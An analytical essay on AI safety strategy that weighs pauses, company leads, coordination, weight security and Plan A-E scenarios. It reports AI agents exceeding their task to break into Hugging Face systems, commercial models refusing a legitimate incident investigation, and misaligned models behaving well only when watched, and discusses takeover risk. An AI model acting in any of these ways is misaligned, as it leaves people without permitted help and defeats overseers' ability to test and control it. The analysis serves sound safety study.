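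Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they want the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially, and governments to follow with an international agreement. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, also wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants them to stop "right now". If they continue without that protection, China could steal the technology in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their own systems were going wrong.

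The two camps partly mean different things by coordination. A treaty with inspections would probably take years, but a handful of companies could agree to pause much sooner. Jurkovic recommends persuading the companies directly, or getting California to require a pause or a major slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack. He thinks most nontechnical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that would produce results too late.

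If only American companies paused, they would soon lose their lead over China. The pause might also come too early. One argument in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake if companies paused now. Both agreed, however, that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Doing so would require little sacrifice and could help on either timeline.

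Short timelines also change which work is worth doing within the other two routes. In alignment, Jurkovic wants some people to focus on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, in case nobody slows down. In defense, patching critical software can help within months, but installing air filters in millions of buildings would take longer.

Moving everyone to the fastest projects would be a mistake, though. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it would be too slow for crucial events in 2027, or if it has no fallback should they come later. Even Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything will not have arrived by 2028. That is a good reason for some people to keep working on treaties and pandemic defenses that will take years.

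## Can a leading developer spend its lead on alignment?

A company that doesn't expect a treaty in time could still slow down on its own while it is ahead of its rivals. It would build its lead as fast as it could, stop making its models more capable once they could do most safety research, and have them work on alignment for the remaining months of its lead. It would then hand further development over to the systems it had learned to trust.

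A leading developer has to use AI for most of its alignment research because its lead is so short. If aligning a superintelligence would take human researchers 25 years and the developer is three months ahead, its AI researchers would have to work 100 times as fast as people. Each week that people spent checking the results would use up about a thirteenth of the lead.

### Five plans, from ten years to nothing

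In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. More political will allows more time for safety work.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | States cooperate closely and slow AI development | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years |
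| C | A leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company gets a little computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. In 2026 he worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A, and he now puts the risk under that plan at about 19%.

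Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D. His estimates help explain why. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers the overall risk by 3 points, while shifting the same amount from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by 3.8 points on his original estimate, or 2.6 on the newer one. The benefits are similar, but persuading a company to support a small safety team is surely much easier than persuading rival states to slow down together.

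This argument assumes political will is fairly hard to change. Someone who thinks a year of good advocacy could make Plan A much more likely would spend the effort on advocacy instead. The estimates are also one person's judgments, and the drop from 45% to 7% or 19% depends mostly on how much alignment researchers could do in ten years.

### A roadmap for Plan C

A roadmap for Plan C, drafted by some contributors to *AI 2040*, assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. But it also predicts that those leaders will lean toward carrying on and will accept a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning. The roadmap would also suit a US government willing to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

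The plan has four phases:

1. In the preparation phase, AI is too weak to be an existential danger or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI makes the labor that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. The company then keeps improving its models while they become much more useful for safety research. They also become capable enough to cause serious harm if they are secretly working against their developers.
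3. The company pauses and spends most of its lead on making its AI trustworthy and good at safety research.
4. After the handoff, AI systems design their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

The first phase may already be ending. Research needs computing power as well as labor, so tripling labor productivity speeds up progress less than threefold. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic could therefore be close to the roadmap's threshold.

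Throughout, the company should use AI to gain more time. For example, AI could design better ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers clearly enough that governments decide to act. If that works, Plan C turns into Plan B or Plan A.

The company should keep some of its lead for after the handoff, because the trusted AI systems will still have to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. If alignment takes few extra resources, they can give the method to everyone. If it takes many, rivals in a hurry won't use it, so the leader has to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The roadmap lists taking over the world among the ways to stop competitors. Anyone worried about AI-enabled coups would count that as another disaster, even if the company's AI stayed loyal.

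The roadmap describes Plan C as a good use of limited resources but doesn't claim that it is safe, and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's ranking, in which a plan better than D should carry a risk below 45%. They can both be true if "most likely" means only that takeover is more probable than any other single outcome. Even so, the admission matters a great deal for the choice between routes, because it comes from people trying to make the plan work.

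### What a few months would buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much a pause helps. It starts from the example used in Gan's model of three racing labs, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

In the model, more capable AI is more dangerous, and safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later system. A company that pauses is still exposed to the models it already runs, but it keeps learning. A short pause lowers the overall risk if

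mA > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from existing models. At the start of the 18 months, if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, mA is about 0.258 and w about 0.002. The benefit of waiting is then around 100 times the cost.

Suppose the company pauses at the start and afterward follows the path it would have taken anyway. Gan's formula gives these risks of catastrophe:

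| Length of pause | With the assumed productivity of safety research | With half that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 68% | 72% |
| 3 months | 55% | 65% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |
| 12 months | 15% | 38% |

A lead of the size that Plan C assumes is therefore well worth spending on alignment, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not if the company had a three-month lead. The results in the table also depend heavily on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of safety assessments and risk caps could cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

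### When to stop

The roadmap would pause later than the start of this period, by default when AI first becomes capable enough to take over safety research and AI development, even though people can't yet trust it to do so. The main reason is that a better AI gets more research done in each month of pause. Researchers can also learn more by studying a stronger model. The roadmap accepts some extra danger on the way to that point in order to have more time there, because it expects the greatest risks to come later.

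They would stop sooner if the company had an unusually large lead, or if it seemed likely to lose control of its models before reaching the threshold. They would also stop sooner if a rival country were progressing mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because the rival would then slow down too and the leader would lose little of its lead. They would continue past the threshold only in special cases, such as when people had strong evidence that a somewhat smarter model would not secretly work against them.

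Gan's results favor starting a 12-month pause immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. A year of research at the start removes about 89% of the later danger, so more productive research could remove little more. Waiting is clearly better only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones. In that case the best start is just after month 9, and the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%.

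A smaller lead makes waiting a little more attractive, because a short pause leaves more danger that better research could reduce. With a three-month pause and the same tripling of productivity, the best time to start under Gan's formula is around month 8, even if early knowledge stays useful. But waiting until then improves on starting at once by less than one percentage point.

Waiting too long can be much worse. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, and those months contain three quarters of the danger. After about month 16.7, a pause makes things worse because the models the company is already running are so dangerous. A company that aimed for the roadmap's threshold and missed it by a few weeks could lose most of the benefit. The roadmap predicts that companies will make roughly this mistake, improving their models too fast and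 never deliberately handing over, so that people gradually become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing.

The case for waiting to spend the lead is strongest if earlier AI can't do the important research. If the main difficulty is a conceptual problem that only much better AI can solve, an early pause could use up the whole lead and achieve very little. Gan assumes instead that research on the first models already produces useful protection. Chen and colleagues' results with automated researchers give some support to stopping early, but the automated researchers fixed only measurable failures.

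### How long is the lead?

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up can take longer than the length of the lead because a follower may move more slowly than the leader did. A rival working at half the leader's speed would need a year to cover six months of the leader's progress. In 2025, the MIRI team estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up.

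But these are leads between countries, and a company that pauses alone has to worry about its nearest competitor. If another American company is one month behind, the leader can pause for only a month without losing its lead, even if every Chinese developer is a year behind. In Gan's model, a one-month pause reduces the risk only from 75% to 68%. American companies can use their longer lead over Chinese developers only if they slow down together, so spending a lead on alignment works much better with some coordination.

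The leader may also overestimate its lead. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival can be further ahead than its latest public model suggests. If a company thinks it is six months ahead and pauses for five months to work on alignment, but its rival is only four months behind, the rival will overtake it before the work is finished.

Theft can shorten the lead much more suddenly, because a rival that copies the leader's current model catches up at once, however far behind it was. Christiano therefore wants companies to protect their models and research secrets before they make further progress. The roadmap's point that a leader can slow down without losing much is compatible with this, but it applies to a rival that can't advance without stealing more. A rival that can steal a nearly finished system and then improve it on its own is far more dangerous to a company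 that has paused.

A short lead also buys more safety when rivals mind losing less, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

### Would a company really stop?

Anthropic used to be the clearest example of a leading developer that had promised to spend its lead on alignment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

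Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

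Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. Anthropic presented the change partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may learn more about the risks the company is taking, but the policy no longer sets a fixed point at which the company must stop.

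People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter pointed out that an earlier explanation of such commitments relied on their leading to government policy and allowed for escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay development "if needed" would be a strange way of saying that a company would delay only if its rivals did too. It seems more natural to read the promise as applying whatever rivals did, although a company that always expected other developers to join in might sincerely have meant that it would delay only if they did.

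The episode weakens the case for Plan C but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's argument is about falling behind, whereas a company following Plan C would pause only while it was still ahead. A company could, without contradicting itself, refuse to stop when its rivals are level and agree to stop for four months when it has a six-month lead. But a company can always find a reason to think its lead is too small. One that wouldn't keep a public promise to pause under competitive pressure can't offer much assurance that it will carry out an unwritten plan under greater pressure.

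The roadmap also considers a company that keeps its pause even if it loses the race. The company would stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into alignment methods that those rivals could use. Giving up the lead would also show governments that the company was serious about the danger. But the rivals might not use the methods, or might use them badly. The roadmap warns that this objection may be self-serving when it comes from a company that wants to stay ahead. It considers it quite plausible that stepping aside will seem the obviously right choice in hindsight, but it doesn't expect chief executives to make that choice.

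Another alternative to the handoff is to develop AI far enough to help enhance human intelligence. The most promising method is to emulate a human brain on a computer, so that people could think as fast as AI. One of the roadmap's authors guesses that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. It would be almost hopeless within the time Plan C allows.

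### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Seven months after Anthropic changed its policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would include its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had occurred. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

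Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. He says current models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the roadmap's argument for pausing late, but Amodei thinks AI is already useful enough to make the extra time worthwhile.

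The proposal has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
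3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. If evaluators found that the company was moving too fast, the commitment wouldn't require it to slow down. Amodei also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The essay is consistent with the February decision in that Anthropic would still slow down substantially only if others did.

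Letting evaluators see training runs could make it much easier for companies to slow down together. Rivals have little reason to trust a company's account of its own progress, but they might trust those evaluators. If three American companies gave evaluators this access and then slowed down together, they could spend much of their country's lead on alignment, instead of only the smaller leads they have over each other.

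### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Such an agreement would need a rule for how fast companies may go. Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%;
- a requirement that companies do AI research only with models that are, for example, nine months old;
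- a cap on risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month.

A monthly cap on risk can allow much more total risk than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 59%. A cap helps most if companies stay far below it for most of that time.

Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a "risk ceiling", which caps the monthly hazard, and a development deadline, which limits how late each advance arrives. The deadline protects the lead over a rival. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% per month for each of three companies, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. Development that would take 18 months at full speed can therefore take at most 30.

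The two promises can conflict because the final model is so dangerous. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard just from operating it would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. The total is about 17 months, which fits within 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule and has to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

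Gan also describes a policy that comes fairly close to this limit. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%, and can use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

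No company would voluntarily do what this low risk requires. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and Gan estimates they would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the company does, although a company with no sales would struggle to pay for the chips. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose about 4%. The regulator would have to choose between the two versions before knowing how productive the research will be.

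## How does each route depend on the other two?

A company that pauses to use its lead for alignment research needs its rivals not to overtake it and thieves not to copy its models. So even an alignment plan that one company could carry out alone depends on some coordination and some defense. Coordination and defense depend just as much on alignment research and on each other.

### Cheap safeguards spread by themselves

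Alignment needs coordination mainly when the safety tax (what developers give up to make AI safe) is high, because they then have more reason to skip alignment, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may also face a trade-off between safety measures and AI progress, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking comparable measures.

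In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger protections, including AI filters that screen requests and answers, against people with modest skills who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It could afford to do this alone, and some other companies have installed similar filters. But by February 2026 it had concluded that some of the more expensive protections it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. These safeguards mostly address misuse and theft rather than misalignment, but cost should affect the spread of alignment methods in much the same way.

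The current policy, which Anthropic last revised in July 2026, reflects this difference. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it. It promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This is a written version of Plan C, but it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
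- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. An agreement would help most in that situation.

A cheap alignment method that worked even on superintelligence would remove much of alignment's dependence on the other two routes. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes this as the big win for alignment research, unlikely to come soon but able to produce a world where aligned systems heavily outnumber misaligned ones. Even then, people would still need to coordinate. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that solved alignment will probably mean AI that follows its owner's orders. If nobody stops such systems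 from spreading, many owners will have AI that can improve itself, and whoever attacks first will probably win. The essay acknowledges good arguments that this isn't inevitable. Still, a cheap method would protect people only from careless developers, not from aggressive ones.

### Security that all three routes need

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals with little compute. The developer's alignment work then no longer protects people from the stolen copy.

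The research organization RAND studied how developers could protect model weights from different kinds of attackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organizations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Amadori concludes in *The Three Filters* that no private company would get to keep a superintelligence, because its own government would take over the project or, failing that, an adversary would probably steal the technology and then sabotage the company.

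The *Playbook* is less pessimistic, because imperfect security can still delay a thief. If each attempt to steal a model takes months, the delay could be as long as the entire lead a company hopes to use for alignment. A thief may also need the software and working methods used with the model.

Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop every kind of copying. Just Security describes campaigns, revealed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading models. AI developers can train their own models on such answers without stealing any weights. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this improves those models.

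Coordination and defense both depend on protecting models from theft. If companies agree to pause, an outsider who steals one of their models can carry on from where they stopped. Giving defenders early access to a model is pointless if attackers already have a copy.

An agreement can also reduce how much security its members need. Anthropic's policy recommends protecting the most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, because developers inside it wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If the United States and China both joined, companies might no longer need to meet the security standard that RAND considers out of reach. But this works only while members keep to the agreement, since a state that secretly planned to leave would have a strong reason to steal a model before it left.

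### Evidence for setting and lifting limits

Governments are unlikely to accept costly limits on AI unless someone can show them what is dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed a set danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says this uncertainty weakened its case for industry-wide action.

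Misalignment may be even harder to demonstrate, because a misaligned model can behave well during a test. The *Playbook* suggests that one convincing example could make a big difference. For example, researchers might train a model until it seemed perfectly behaved, then look at its internal activity and find it checking every situation for a chance to misbehave unnoticed. So far, real incidents seem to have influenced governments more than tests have, since the White House Accord followed a series of such incidents.

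Negotiators also need alignment research to know when to lift the limits. If nobody can distinguish an aligned system from one that only behaves well when watched, governments must either keep the limits indefinitely or lift them on a guess. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith treats the ability to track and forecast risk as a separate "security factor", alongside making AI safe and restraining its development. This distinction is useful because a test that reliably detected misalignment would help negotiators even if researchers didn't yet know how to fix it.

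### Outsiders, attackers and defenders' time

Every agreement so far leaves someone out. Only American companies signed the White House Accord, for example. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it was well behind the leading American models at hacking but helped with attacks without objecting. An agreement among American companies therefore has to come with defenses against whatever models like K3 can do, and the better those defenses are, the more developers can stay outside the agreement without undermining it.

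Defenders need time to prepare, so they depend on developers to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and offered it to about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first group found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But the time defenders have also depends on Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards.

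AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

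More time is valuable only if defenders can use it. In three extra months, maintainers working at their current pace would fix fewer than 300 of the nearly 4,500 unfixed open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported.

One developer can't secure this time alone. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its next model, but attackers can download a model from DeepSeek that is better at hacking. A government can set rules for both companies. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The rules were still a draft, and export controls alone wouldn't stop attackers inside the country.

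Defenders also need AI that does what they intend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate after AI agents broke into its systems in July. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

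Hugging Face had to trust GLM-5.2's account of the attack. If the model had been misaligned and left out a few important events, staff checking a small sample of the records would probably not have noticed. The attack was also partly an alignment failure, since the intruders were OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their task. Better alignment would have weakened the attack and made the model Hugging Face used for defense more dependable.

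### Are the routes substitutes or complements?

A plan might need success on all three routes, or success on one might make up for failure on another. The three pillars model takes a middle position. Its pillars are technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination among the organizations able to deploy powerful AI. Progress on each pillar earns points, and humanity needs about 100 in total. A split of 33, 33 and 34 would be enough, and so would 90, 5 and 5. But every pillar generally needs a little progress, because even a cheap alignment method is useless until the leading developers adopt it.

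In one scenario written to illustrate the model, Google DeepMind has a large alignment team and has almost finished an aligned system when it hears, wrongly, that Microsoft is about to deploy its own. DeepMind deploys its system early and loses control of it.

The model has no pillar for defense because it assumes that deploying a misaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. If defense could contain the first few misaligned systems, people would have more time to reach 100 points.

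A multiplicative model treats the routes as strict complements, so all three must succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that coordination has a 0.3 chance of success, alignment 0.6 and defense 0.8. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144. The next table shows the effect of raising one of these chances by 0.1, and compares this with the case where any one success is enough.

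| Change | All three must succeed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 0.944 |
| Coordination rises to 0.4 | 0.192 | 0.952 |
| Alignment rises to 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.958 |
| Defense rises to 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.972 |

If all three routes must succeed, improving coordination helps most because it has the lowest chance of success. If any one is enough, improving defense helps most because it has the highest. In the pillars model, a percentage point helps equally whichever route it is added to, so people should work on the route whose chance is easiest to raise. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still choose different priorities if they disagree about how the routes combine.

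Cost can also change which improvement is the better investment. When all three routes must succeed, the improvement in coordination adds 0.048 to the overall chance of success, and the improvement in defense adds 0.018. Defense is then the better investment if the improvement in coordination costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the improvement in defense, which it might well do.

The three routes' chances of success are not independent. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to be on good or bad terms. With good relations, coordination has a 0.5 chance of success, and alignment and defense have 0.9 each. With bad relations, the chances are 0.1 for coordination, 0.3 for alignment and 0.7 for defense. The averages are therefore 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If the routes were independent, those averages would give a 0.144 chance that all three succeed and a 0.944 chance that at least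 one does. Because successes tend to occur together, the chance that all three succeed is higher, at 0.213. Failures also tend to occur together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower, at 0.903.

When the routes share a cause like this, working on the cause may be better than working on any single route. If the probability of good relations rose from 50% to 60%, the chance that all three routes succeed would rise to 0.251. That is higher than a 0.1 improvement in alignment or defense would achieve, but lower than the same improvement in coordination would.

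Whether the three routes are substitutes or complements depends on the danger. They are partly substitutes against ordinary hackers, since faster patching lets society cope with attack tools that spread faster. They are closer to complements against a misaligned superintelligence. A halt in AI development can make up for missing alignment methods while it lasts, but defense probably can't make up for the failure of both alignment and coordination.

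The multiplicative example also leaves out how progress on one route can help another. Suppose that improving alignment from 0.6 to 0.7 also produced better tests, which led governments to act and raised coordination from 0.3 to 0.35. The chance that all three succeed would then be 0.35 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.196, slightly more than the 0.192 from raising coordination directly to 0.4. Alignment research would then be the better choice, even though coordination would still be the bottleneck.

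## How can work on one route undermine another?

Work on one route can undermine another through the same links that let it help. An alignment method that makes AI more obedient also makes it more obedient to criminals, and a pause that only some developers keep can let the others take the lead. Researchers have demonstrated parts of these conflicts, but most of the evidence comes from theoretical models and arguments.

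### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Someone who wants to seize power with a very capable AI system must be able to rely on it throughout a long plan. A badly misaligned system would be nearly useless for this, because it wouldn't reliably do what its user wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) therefore argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment methods lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

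| Method | How it could help a misuser |
|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, in which people or an AI rate the model's answers | It makes the model more helpful to everyone, and a new owner can use it to replace the model's earlier training |
| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait such as honesty | The same technique can make the model dishonest |
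| Corrigibility, which means that the model accepts correction | Whoever controls the model can give it new goals |
| Robustness, which keeps behavior stable in unusual situations | Probably little, because it doesn't choose the behavior |

The danger also depends on how much access people have to a model. Anyone who can chat with it can try to trick it into ignoring its training. Retraining it requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone try all three.

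Developers also use feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, which partly offsets the problem. But removing the refusals takes little effort, and the model stays helpful without them. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that constitutional AI, their method of having an AI give the feedback, would also make it easier to train harmful systems.

In principle, developers could avoid the conflict by aligning AI with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that nobody could direct it against anyone else. A system with such fixed goals would be harder to misuse than one that follows its owner's changing wishes, but also harder to correct if the developers had chosen the goals badly. Corrigibility would let them correct that mistake, but it would also make the system useful to whoever takes control of it.

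People get around refusals in practice, so that part of the argument is well established. The claim that better alignment raises the risk of a catastrophe rests only on argument, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They recommend more work on robustness and AI control, and above all better governance. External risk assessments, liability for harm and checks on customers can reduce misuse without making misalignment more likely.

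### When safer AI speeds up the race

A model that follows instructions is also a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods in the table, began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. The method made AI more commercially attractive, though nobody knows how much slower the race would have been without it.

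Making AI safer can also lead companies to take more risk, much as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade off safety and performance. In the model, a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance, but companies respond by choosing higher performance, and competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

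If companies are already so reckless that more performance would be prohibitively expensive, any safety improvement reduces the risk. If they are moderately careful, only large improvements are sure to help. A safety breakthrough could even raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. In Gan's model of three racing labs, companies also respond to better safety research by taking more risks, but this cancels only part of the gain.

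Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms implies that alignment research can undermine coordination by making racing less dangerous. Suppose the firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard from running ahead of safety is at least 20% a year. If alignment researchers cut that hazard from 30% to 15%, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. Racing for five years at the lower hazard carries about a 53% chance of disaster, whereas firms that paced themselves would be in danger only until safety caught up.

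Research that makes safety catch up faster can instead make it easier for firms to pace themselves. If the safety threshold rises at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 20% to 12%, so the firms could pace themselves even at a hazard of 15%. Alignment work that only makes recklessness less dangerous is therefore more likely to prolong a race than work that shortens the wait for safe AI.

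Visible safety work might also reassure governments too early. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, speaking at the White House about the September accord, stressed the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. If voluntary audits satisfy the public, lawmakers will feel less pressure to act. But the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, so the audits might equally become the basis for regulation. This conflict is still hypothetical. Publishing what auditors find, including failures, would make false reassurance less likely.

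### Racing for a decisive advantage

A government that races to build aligned superintelligence first makes coordination harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race also defeats its own purpose. They take two assumptions from people who favor racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both hold, a race makes three dangers much worse.

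The most immediate danger of racing for a decisive advantage is war. Such an advantage would stop other countries' nuclear weapons from deterring anyone, so a rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The racing country could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project or thought they could win. If they didn't understand the stakes, there would be no need to race them. A project that large would be hard to hide. And if they thought they could win, the race would be close, leaving the front-runner no time for safety.

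Loss of control also becomes more likely. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a very fast leap in capability. Such a leap gives researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if they did learn, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower their own country's institutions as well as the country's enemies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs:

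- If both states hold back, each gets 10.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let q be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is better if

10q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/9.

Each state therefore needs to be only about 11% confident that the other won't race. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth so little. If it were worth 9, each state would need more than 50% confidence, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other did. The argument should persuade a government that expects even winning the race to turn out badly, but not one that trusts its engineers to control superintelligence and its courts to keep those engineers in check.

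Another example from the paper shows why inspections still matter. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

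Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. They also point out that a country that starts a race may lose it. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing.

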